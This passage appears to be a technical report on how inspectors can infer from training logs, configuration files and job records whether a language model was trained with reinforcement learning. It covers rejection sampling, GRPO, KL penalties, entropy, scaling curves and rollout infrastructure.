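When rewards are 0 or 1 and no average is subtracted from them, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update, so a reinforcement learning update can be nearly identical to fine-tuning on the successful answers. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and GRPO descend, and the proof also covers sampling methods that raise the share of successes. The updates differ only in scale, because REINFORCE averages over all answers and fine-tuning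 averages over the successes. If one answer in four succeeds, the REINFORCE gradient is a quarter as large as the fine-tuning gradient.

One round of selection can move the model only so far. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that without negative examples the policy has an incentive to stay close to the model that wrote the data, which limits progress until the developer generates new answers. For best-of-n selection, the limit is the KL formula already given for that method, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Rank all the answers a model might write to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be the share that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the KL divergence of the selected answers from the model is

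$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 16$ this is about 1.84 nats. It is exact if no two answers tie and an upper bound if some do.

A developer can exceed the bound on hard problems by dropping every prompt for which the model gave no right answer. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the distribution of its right answers is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its full distribution. Repeated rounds also exceed the bound. If the model learned each selection perfectly and the scorer stayed the same, two rounds with 16 answers each would equal one round with 256, at 4.5 nats, and each further round would add about 2.8. Nineteen rounds would pass 50 nats, so a KL that high rules out a single round of best-of-16 but not a long series of them.

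### How much performance the simpler method gives up

The unrevealing logs of rejection sampling would matter less if it worked much worse than reinforcement learning, because few developers would then rely on it for a final model. Xiong and colleagues compared the two methods on two open models. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 prompts drawn from a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Their RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. The scores are percentages averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

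| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT scored almost the same as PPO on the Qwen model and came within 4 points of GRPO, while RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its entropy fell quickly, its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO eventually overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of negative examples, without which the policy soon stops trying different solutions. In further tests with REINFORCE, much of GRPO's advantage came from ignoring prompts on which every answer was wrong.

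These were all single-turn mathematics problems. *Agent Q*, however, reports that such filtering methods tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, especially in reasoning, and that its own experimental results largely support this. The comparison by Xiong and colleagues is better controlled, but the gap may not be as small for agents.

The experiment also shows how much a log's contents depend on the software. Xiong and colleagues ran RAFT inside verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning, and could plot its reward at every step. A developer who ran the same algorithm as a generation script followed by a supervised job would have no reward series in the training log. RAFT++ is easier to recognise in either setup, because its update needs the probabilities from generation and so can produce a clip fraction.

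### Is supervised training on selected data reinforcement learning?

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the answer is yes, in the sense that such training maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when the reward is sparse. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write out the proof. Let the reward $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the source of the data, let $c$ be its success rate, and let $D^+$ be the correct answers. Since $u \ge 1 + \ln u$ for every positive $u$, the expected reward satisfies

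$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}R\right] \;\ge\; c\,\big(1 + \mathbb{E}_{D^+}[\ln \pi_\theta - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\big).$$

Only the term with $\ln\pi_\theta$ changes during training, and maximising it is supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers. Suppose "yes" is correct and the source of the data writes it half the time. A policy that writes "yes" 80% of the time has an expected reward of 0.8, while the lower bound is 0.74. If the policy always writes "yes", the expected reward is 1 and the bound is 0.85. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from the source, and generating fresh data from the current policy makes it exact again. Qin and Springenberg use this to derive a reweighted form of supervised training that stays closer to reinforcement learning, and they report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

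The mathematics is sound, but it would make a poor legal definition because it applies to any file of good examples, including solutions that people wrote years before the run. A rule built on it would cover nearly all fine-tuning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which rewrites the supervised gradient as a reinforcement learning gradient, calls this reading solely a theoretical lens. An inspector can still use the condition under which the supervised and reinforcement learning gradients coincide, which is that the current model wrote the data and someone or something selected them by outcome. An ordinary loss curve doesn't show whether that condition holds.

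The same theory has led to supervised methods that show some signs of reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues weight each example by the model's own probability for it and add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself. On medical questions, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 31.4% to 42.0%, about as much as the reinforcement learning method DAPO did in their comparison. Their configuration has a KL coefficient of 0.05 and their results include a KL curve, but the model trains on a fixed file and generates no text during training. A reference policy and a KL coefficient are therefore no longer good evidence of reinforcement learning.

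### Agents made without a reinforcement learning log

Training logs for agents can mislead in the same way. A developer can collect transcripts of an agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and train another model to reproduce them. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes the usual pattern as a strong teacher that acts and a student that imitates the full text. The paper's own model chooses which of 21 specialised agents should act next. Its training data includes a transcript only if a compiler and a validating program confirm that the transcript ended in a valid plan.

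*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is an extreme example, with only 78 transcripts. Four doctoral students worked with OpenAI's GPT-5 on software and research tasks, repeating each task until it succeeded. The transcripts average about 42,000 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on them raised the score of GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, from 45.1% to 73.5% on AgencyBench, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. A smaller version of the model improved from 17.0% to 34.3%. Fine-tuning the large model on 10,000 transcripts from another collection raised its score to only 47.8%.

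The size of this gain is somewhat suspect. Xiao and colleagues' example of a user's request, a board game built in five stages, closely resembles one of the ten tasks on AgencyBench. On other benchmarks, tested without command-line tools, the model's average rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%. GLM-4.5 was also already an agentic model. The experiment is good evidence that a supervised run can improve an existing agent, but weak evidence that 78 transcripts could turn a plain language model into one.

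LIMI is also a case of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). If the teacher learned to act through reinforcement learning, the student can acquire some of the same behaviour, but the rewards and rollouts remain in the teacher's records, possibly at another company. According to Hugging Face's summary of the work on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, distillation was more effective for small models than reinforcement learning from scratch.

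Supervised training on transcripts now often comes before reinforcement learning. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search and write reports, calls this supervised stage a common "cold start" and says its data comes from stronger models or from the model's own output over repeated rounds. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system for training agents that operate computers, runs several rounds of supervised training on verified transcripts, each starting from the same base checkpoint with a larger collection. It then applies reinforcement learning to get past a plateau in performance. Without that last stage, its developers would still have had a trained computer-use agent, and their logs would have been ordinary supervised training logs.

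Evolution strategies avoid the usual signs in another way. The program makes many copies of the model, adds a small random change $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each, lets every copy attempt the tasks, and records a score $R_i$. It then updates

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes, and each $\epsilon_i$ is a random vector that the program multiplies by $\sigma$ before adding it to the weights. Take a single weight and two copies, one with the weight raised by 0.01 and one with it lowered by 0.01. If they score 0.52 and 0.48, the estimated slope is 0.04 divided by 0.02, or 2, and the program raises the weight.

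This method never computes the gradient of a loss, so it doesn't need token probabilities, and its log has no gradient norm from backpropagation, no critic metrics and no clip fraction. It does need scores, and the model produces its own training experience during the run. It is therefore reinforcement learning under any definition based on trial and error, but an inspector looking for PPO's metrics would find hardly any of them. The job record would also look unusual, with many copies of a model generating text and no process running backpropagation.

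### What missing signs prove, and which traces remain

A log without rewards, advantages or clip fractions shows that one program did not record them. If the log is complete, the program probably did not weight its examples by reward either. But the log doesn't show how the examples were produced, so an inspector can't conclude from a clean supervised log that the developer did no reinforcement learning, let alone that the resulting model is not an agent.

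Rejection sampling does leave traces outside the training log. Since its progress depends on fresh answers, the job record of repeated rounds alternates between generation and training:

```
job 5101  09:00-13:10  generate.py  weights: ckpt_0  answers: 16
job 5102  13:15-13:40  score.py     kept: 1 in 16
job 5103  13:45-14:35  sft.py       start: ckpt_0    output: ckpt_1
job 5104  14:40-18:50  generate.py  weights: ckpt_1  answers: 16
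```

The most informative entry in this invented record is the last, in which the checkpoint from the training job writes the next batch of data. A single round could be ordinary synthetic data generation, and a developer might generate text with a new checkpoint only to evaluate it. The evidence for reinforcement learning becomes strong when the generated files reappear as input to the next supervised job.

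A second trace is how computation is divided between generating answers and training on them. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating it. If the developer generates 16 answers of similar length for each one used in training, generation takes about five times as much computation as training. Even a small training file can therefore require a large amount of generation. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an industry analysis, that the reasoning stage of Alibaba's Qwen models used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, but that selecting suitable ones took a substantial amount of computation.

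The data files may record which model wrote each text, when, and with what score. If the developer also kept the rejected attempts, an inspector can see that someone selected the texts by outcome. Without these records, the loss can still hint that the model wrote its own training data. On text that a model sampled itself at temperature 1, its average cross-entropy equals its average entropy. For example, a policy that gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50 nats and an average loss of 0.50 nats on its own samples, but its loss would be 0.92 nats on text with equal numbers of both. A supervised log in which loss and entropy start out nearly equal is therefore consistent with self-written data. This is weak evidence, because filtering shifts the loss and a well-calibrated model would show the same equality on text similar to its pre-training data.

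Distillation can remove most of these traces from the developer's own cluster. If another company's model wrote the transcripts, the developer's job record may show no large generation job, and the developer's checkpoints never generate training data. The text in the training file is the remaining evidence. In a case like LIMI, that text alternates between tool calls and their results, which shows that the developer trained the model to act over many steps, even though the run was entirely supervised.

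## 2025: what remained in the log after the critic and the KL penalty were dropped

In 2025, several familiar metrics disappeared from the logs even of runs that developers openly described as reinforcement learning. The change began in January, when DeepSeek released R1 and explained how it had trained the model, without a reward model, to reason on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) credits DeepSeek with the first comprehensive account of such training. It puts the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an experimental version, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation for pre-training. DeepSeek used GRPO, an algorithm its researchers had introduced a year earlier for mathematics, and R1's success brought it into wide use.

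Newer recipes drop two of the four networks in a PPO run, the critic and the reward model, and use a checking program in place of the reward model. If the developer also drops the KL penalty, training no longer needs the frozen reference copy, and the policy is the only network left. Five of the ten series in the early TRL log measured the critic or the KL penalty, so they disappear from the log even though the training is still reinforcement learning.

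### An advantage without a critic

A policy-gradient update can subtract any number $b$ from the reward of an answer $y$, provided that $b$ does not depend on that answer. On average the subtraction changes nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,b\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)\,] = b\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

A good choice of $b$ does reduce the noise in the update. PPO takes it from the critic, and GRPO uses $\bar r$, the average reward of the $G$ answers to the same prompt. This average includes the answer in question, which seems to break the condition, but a little algebra gives

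$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(r_i - \bar r_{-i}\big),$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of the other answers. The only effect is a constant factor, 7/8 for eight answers. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as in the earlier example with four answers, gives the advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose three of eight answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. Unlike in PPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage.

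When a share $m$ of the answers is right, each right answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-m)/m}$ and each wrong answer gets $-\sqrt{m/(1-m)}$. A group of eight can produce only seven such pairs, from 2.65 and −0.38 for one right answer to 0.38 and −2.65 for seven. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0, as *DAPO* does, leaves the pairs unchanged, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

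The exact values depend on the software. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ rather than $G$. Here it is 0.518, which gives advantages of 1.21 and −0.72. Hugging Face's manual also describes a setting that skips the division, because dividing by each group's own spread can give prompts different weights according to their difficulty. The advantages are then 0.625 and −0.375. A third setting divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Khatri and colleagues found that all three performed about equally well, so an inspector should expect to see any of them. The advantages sum to zero within the group under every setting.

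### The missing KL series

GRPO as DeepSeek published it puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than in the reward. A log from such a run can therefore contain a KL column and still fail the old test of whether the total reward equals the score minus $\beta$ times the KL.

Many later recipes dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that training from human feedback aims to improve a model without moving it far from its starting point, while a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far. Khatri and colleagues also began from GRPO without a KL term, in line with the published recipes for Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax's M1. In 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, also gave a training objective with no KL term.

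Hugging Face's GRPO program sets the KL coefficient to zero by default and logs the KL divergence only when the coefficient is not zero. A log may therefore lack a KL series because the developer accepted the defaults, not because they hid anything. An inspector can still estimate the divergence from newly generated answers if the developer kept the starting weights and later checkpoints.

Some training runs still use a critic or a KL penalty. Khatri and colleagues write that ProRL, a long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, relied on a KL penalty for stability. They also write that VAPO, a version of PPO with a critic, outperformed methods without one, and that ByteDance used it to train large models.

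### Groups that contribute nothing

Comparing answers has a weakness that the critic did not have. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, independently each time, the chance that all $G$ answers receive the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

When this happens, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

| Chance of a right answer | 8 answers | 16 answers | 128 answers |
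|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | below 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | below 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 28% |

Hugging Face's program logs the share of groups with identical rewards as `frac_reward_zero_std`. This share can differ widely between runs with the same average reward. If the policy has a 50% chance of solving each prompt, the average reward is 0.5 and 0.8% of groups of eight have identical rewards. If it has a 99% chance on half the prompts and a 1% chance on the other half, the average is still 0.5, but 92% of groups have identical rewards.

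Developers track the number of prompts with only right answers because it rises as the model improves. In the runs behind *DAPO*, this rise left fewer useful groups in the batch and made the gradient noisier. DAPO therefore keeps generating until the batch is full of groups with both right and wrong answers. With eight answers per prompt and a success rate of 0.9, that takes 1.76 times as many prompts. DAPO added its changes to GRPO one at a time, and this one raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition the most, from 42 to 50.

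Other recipes filter differently. Khatri and colleagues drop uniform groups without replacing them, and permanently remove any prompt once the model answers it correctly at least 90% of the time. Microsoft AI generates 16 answers to a prompt and discards it unless 5% to 80% of them are right. It then generates the rest of a group of 128 answers and uses the group only if 10% to 80% are right.

These filters also change how the reward curve looks. If a program with Microsoft AI's filter records the pass rate only for the groups it uses, that rate can't exceed 80%, however capable the model becomes, so a flat reward curve in such a log doesn't show that the model has stopped learning. The share of uniform groups in the log would always be zero.

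A penalty for long answers gives eight right answers of different lengths slightly different rewards, so the group no longer counts as uniform. The rewards are also no longer just 0 and 1, so their average no longer determines their standard deviation.

### Response length and the dispute over its cause

The best-known curve from R1 shows answer length. R1-Zero's average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and DeepSeek interpreted this as the model learning to spend more time thinking. *DAPO* offers a similar interpretation. Longer answers leave room for checking and revising earlier steps, which its model hardly ever did at the start of training but began to do later. However, length can also stagnate or fall for long periods, as it did in both DAPO's and DeepSeek's training.

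*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that average answer length can grow without any benefit to reasoning, a finding Hugging Face's manual summarises. The cause is that the original GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.77, but one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, each token of the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For right answers, the same division favours short ones. The paper proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, which removes the bias by dividing by a constant instead.

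DAPO gives every token in a group equal weight and reports that the original averaging caused an unhealthy rise in both length and entropy. Answers still became longer overall with DAPO. According to Hugging Face's manual, DAPO's formula reduces the bias without eliminating it, so this result alone can't show whether answers grew because of the bias or because longer answers help. Khatri and colleagues provide better evidence that long answers help. Raising the length limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but increased the estimated final pass rate from 61.0% to 64.5%. Both explanations are probably partly right.

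In newer runs, the length curve may reflect the configuration more than the model. Microsoft AI started with a limit of 8,000 tokens and doubled it in steps to 128,000. Until the last stage, it also subtracted a length penalty from the reward, equal to 0.25 times the prompt's pass rate times the share of the limit that the answer used. An answer that used half the limit on a prompt with an 80% pass rate lost 0.1. Khatri and colleagues instead interrupted long reasoning after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens by inserting a sentence telling the model to give its final answer, so even single-turn rollouts can contain text the model did not write.

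Training logs also record the share of answers cut off at the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable when this share reached 10% to 15%. When they trained a model with 8 billion parameters using ScaleRL, the recipe they assembled from their best settings, the share stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. Hugging Face calls this share `completions/clipped_ratio`, which is easily confused with `clip_ratio/region_mean`, the share of tokens affected by PPO-style clipping.

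### Entropy that falls, rises or stays level

In many runs of this period, entropy fell quickly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms, all without a KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain on validation problems. They described the relation between performance $R$ and entropy $H$ by

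$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. At zero entropy, performance reaches its ceiling of $b - a$. The two percentages are consistent with the formula. Whatever the constants, a model that starts at 0.3 nats and ends near zero has made 76% of its gain by the time it has lost 73% of its entropy.

*PEAR* (2025), a paper on shortening chains of reasoning, attributes the fall in entropy to updates that give a high advantage to tokens that were already likely. Suppose again that the policy gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.50 nats. Raising "yes" to 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33, while raising "no" to 0.3 increases it to 0.61. The policy samples "yes" four times as often, so if both answers are equally good, training has many more chances to reinforce "yes".

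Clipping adds to the effect. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 before it stops contributing. For a token at 0.9, the cap is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. Entropy then rose slowly during training, and *DAPO* found that a slow rise helped performance.

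That result conflicts with the formula, in which higher entropy means lower performance. Khatri and colleagues also doubt that entropy predicts results. Entropy fell in all their runs, but it was almost the same at each step for batches of 768 and 2,048 answers, even though the larger batch did much better on separate benchmarks. verl's *Recipe*, a manual page for two methods that Cui and colleagues designed to slow the fall in entropy, reports average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The formula probably describes particular recipes well, but it doesn't hold for every reinforcement learning run.

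By 2026, developers could also hold entropy steady. Microsoft AI gives the policy a target of 0.3 and adjusts the upper clipping limit after every step. The limit is 2.5 plus a number $k$, which changes according to

$$k \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(k + 0.25\,\mathrm{sign}(0.3 - H),\ 0,\ 2.5\big).$$

$k$ starts at 0 and can take only eleven values. It rises by 0.25 when entropy is too low, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, and falls by 0.25 when entropy is too high. An inspector who expected entropy to fall would see it stay nearly level. The logged values of $k$ would be much stronger evidence of reinforcement learning, because supervised training has nothing to clip.

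Falling entropy is a weak sign of reinforcement learning, since supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts can also make a model's predictions more concentrated. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy also fell on the prompts themselves, and faster on prompts from the training subject than on others. Measuring this requires saved checkpoints rather than a log. It may help an inspector find out which subject a developer trained on, even if it doesn't identify the method.

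### Reward against computation

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with the computation $C$ used in reinforcement learning. They fitted the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

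For the largest run on the 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the earliest part, gave $A$ as 0.645, $B$ as 1.70 and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ as 10,909 GPU-hours. On this curve, the model makes 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The measured pass rate followed the prediction closely. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which was clearly wrong. Across three repeated runs of ScaleRL, the estimated ceiling varied by at most 0.015.

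This curve comes from separate evaluations, not from the reward column of a training log. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 steps. *DAPO* found that the final reward on training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on separate problems. An inspector who wants to apply the formula therefore needs the evaluation records as well as the training log.

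A test from October 2026 also shows that the exact shape of the curve reveals little. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, and in a second run added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. Afterwards, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

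The similarity arises because the middle of an S-shaped curve is almost straight. With a $B$ of 1.92, the value for ScaleRL's standard run, doubling the computation around the midpoint adds about a third of the total gain. Microsoft AI reports a log-linear climb over thousands of steps, so a run without a visible plateau is also normal. Bounded measures such as accuracy often follow an S-shaped curve in other kinds of training too, so the shape can support other evidence of reinforcement learning but isn't enough on its own.

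### Reinforcement learning during pre-training

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after pre-training, but two methods from 2025 make the stage of a run a less reliable sign of whether it uses reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, from Microsoft researchers, the policy reads ordinary text and writes out some reasoning before predicting what comes next. It earns a reward if the prediction matches the real text, so the average reward measures next-token accuracy, which Hugging Face's supervised program also logs.

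*RLP*, from Nvidia researchers, rewards reasoning by how much it helps the prediction:

$$r = \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \ln \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the actual next token, $c$ is the reasoning that the policy wrote, and $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of $x_t$ from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92 nats. Computing this reward requires no human judgment or separate reward model.

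In both methods the data file can look like ordinary pre-training text, with no list of problems and no answer key, and a job record might accurately label the run "pretraining". But the model generates text during training, which it doesn't do in ordinary pre-training. If the policy writes eight pieces of reasoning of 500 tokens each for one position, it generates 4,000 tokens to learn from a single token of the file.

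The label "reinforcement learning" can also be incomplete. When a run collapsed or a better base model became available, Microsoft AI collected about a million successful answers from the earlier run, fine-tuned a fresh checkpoint on them with ordinary supervised training, and then resumed reinforcement learning. An inspector therefore has to trace a checkpoint through every job that produced it, whatever each stage is called.

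### What current recipes still record

Current recipes can omit the critic and the KL penalty, but they still have to generate answers, score them and limit the size of the updates. Developers also need to know when a run is failing. *DAPO* names reward, answer length and entropy as essential measurements, and nearly every current recipe records at least these. Hugging Face's program records several others by default.

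| Quantity | Hugging Face's log key | Could a supervised run record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | `reward` | Yes, by scoring sample answers as a test |
| Spread of rewards | `reward_std` | Yes, in the same test |
| Share of uniform groups | `frac_reward_zero_std` | Yes, if the test uses several answers per prompt |
| Answer length | `completions/mean_length` | Yes, for sample answers or target texts |
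| Share of unfinished answers | `completions/clipped_ratio` | Yes, for sample answers |
| Entropy | `entropy` | Yes |
| Share of clipped tokens | `clip_ratio/region_mean` | No |

Many developers also track the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. The clipping series is the most specific entry in the table, but it can be zero throughout under Hugging Face's default of one update per batch. The other series are stronger evidence when they appear together at every training step, because developers have little reason to generate and score groups of answers that often in a supervised run. The step time in Hugging Face's log includes the time spent generating those answers.

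## Since 2025: rollout workers and weight transfers in configuration files and job records

In many reinforcement learning runs, generating answers takes longer than learning from them. A model generates one token at a time, and the chip must reread the model's weights for each one. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) explains that memory speed therefore limits generation speed. Training processes whole texts at once and depends more on arithmetic speed.

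Developers of large runs therefore use separate software for each task. The generator is an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which companies also use to serve finished models to customers. A scorer turns each answer into a reward, and a trainer computes the updates. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes the same division in open-source systems, where the scorer is part of the model's environment. The division leaves evidence outside the metric series. The configuration file has settings for a generator, the job record lists the generator's processes, and the trainer keeps sending the generator new weights.

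### One batch around the loop

Take an invented run that trains on 128 prompts at a time, with eight answers to each. An event log for one batch might look like this:

```
time    process     event                      policy version
09:00   generator   starts 1,024 rollouts      40
09:07   scorer      returns 1,024 rewards      40
09:08   trainer     starts update              40
09:09   trainer     finishes update            41
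09:10   generator   receives new weights       41
09:10   generator   starts 1,024 rollouts      41
```

Version 40 of the policy generates the answers, the trainer uses them to make version 41, and version 41 generates the next batch. In a supervised run, the trainer would keep the new weights or save them to disk.

Microsoft AI built a larger version of this loop, called Rocket, to train MAI-Thinking-1. A controller sends each task to a problem worker, which requests many rollouts of it from rollout workers. A rollout worker sends the prompt to an inference server, collects the answer and usually grades it. If grading requires comparing several answers, the problem worker does it instead. The problem worker then computes the advantages, and the controller passes suitable rollouts to the trainer. The trainer receives the advantages along with the text, so an inspector won't find the comparison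 of rewards in the training program.

The trainer and the inference servers divide the model among their chips differently and may store it in different formats, so returning the weights takes more than copying a file. When a job starts, Rocket computes a plan that lists which piece of the model goes from which training chip to which inference chip, and it reuses the plan for every transfer. It can send weights to several groups of servers in parallel, for example 36 servers in four groups of nine. A second program counts the live inference servers, routers, rollout workers and training processes, and restarts the job if too few of any kind remain. The transfer plan and these counts are both useful records of the loop.

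### A reinforcement learning configuration and a supervised one

The same structure appears in a configuration file for the verl framework. The extract below follows verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language list of settings, with shortened file paths. The engine, the eight answers per prompt and GRPO are example values, and the rest are defaults.

```
data:
  train_files: gsm8k/train.parquet
  prompt_key: prompt
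  max_response_length: 512
actor_rollout_ref:
  model:
    path: deepseek-llm-7b-chat
  hybrid_engine: true
  actor:
    optim:
      lr: 1e-6
    clip_ratio: 0.2
    use_kl_loss: false
  rollout:
    name: vllm
    temperature: 1.0
    n: 8
    load_format: dummy
    calculate_log_probs: false
  ref:
    strategy: fsdp
reward:
  custom_reward_function:
    name: compute_score
algorithm:
  adv_estimator: grpo
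```

The heading `actor_rollout_ref` covers three uses of one model. The actor is the policy being trained, the rollout is the same policy running in the inference engine, and `ref` is the frozen reference policy. The `ref` section appears even in runs without a reference policy. According to nano-verl's *Config Explanation*, an older English guide to these settings, the program uses the reference model only if the developer turns on a KL penalty, and both options for doing this are off by default.

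The rollout section is the most informative about the kind of training. A temperature of 1.0 makes the engine sample tokens according to the policy's own probabilities, and `n` is the number of answers per prompt. At temperature 0 the engine always picks the most likely token, so in principle all eight answers would be identical, their rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from GRPO. For validation, where variety isn't needed, the defaults are temperature 0 and one answer. The setting `load_format: dummy` starts the engine with random weights. Apart from speed tests, this makes sense only if another program will then supply the real ones.

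A supervised configuration names a data column with the target text, where this one names only a column of prompts. It has a model, a learning rate and a batch size, but no rollout engine, number of answers per prompt, reward function or way of estimating advantages. It may contain sampling settings for evaluation. Microsoft AI used both kinds of training on the same model, and published typical settings for each:

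| Setting | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001, constant | 0.000017, falling to 0.0000052 |
| Weight decay | None | 0.001 |
| Sequences per batch, after packing | 7,040 | 2,048 |
| Answers per prompt | 128 | No function |
| Share of probability sampled from (top-p) | 0.97 | No function |
| Training steps per generator update | 5 | No function |
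| Oldest rollouts allowed | 8 generator updates | No function |

The first three rows reflect choices that developers could make differently for either kind of training. The last four are much better evidence of reinforcement learning, because they control a generator that supervised training doesn't have.

verl's default settings limit what an inspector can expect to find. It saves rollouts only if the developer gives it a folder, so an inspector may find a run's complete configuration file but none of its answers. Its settings for training over several turns are also off by default. The default `hybrid_engine: true` makes the trainer and the generator share the same chips, so the job record may not list a separate generator, as with Hugging Face's library.

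### How much of a run goes into rollouts

Microsoft AI used 4,864 Nvidia GB300 chips for its largest reinforcement learning job. It assigned 4,096 to inference and 768 to the trainer, so 84% of the chips generated text. A job record with these figures would be hard to explain as supervised fine-tuning, even if the job's name were misleading.

Smaller runs vary more. Chen and colleagues report four experiments in which open models learned to write software:

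| Model | Trainer GPUs | Generator GPUs | Time the trainer spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 64 | 192 | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 32, later 48 | 24 | 30–60% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, second setup | 32 | 64 | 60% |

In the third experiment the trainer had more chips than the generator, so a small generator doesn't rule out reinforcement learning. In the first experiment the trainer could process 2.75 rollouts per second but received only 1.95, so it was idle about 30% of the time. A supervised trainer that reads from a file is unlikely to wait this long.

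The generator also produces much text that never reaches the trainer. In the first experiment it started more rollouts than it needed, stopped once it had enough, and discarded 60% of those it had started. With GLM-5, on average 55% of the problems were so easy that every answer passed, which gave the trainer nothing to learn from. An inspector who finds far more generated tokens than training tokens therefore can't conclude from the difference that the developer has hidden a second training run.

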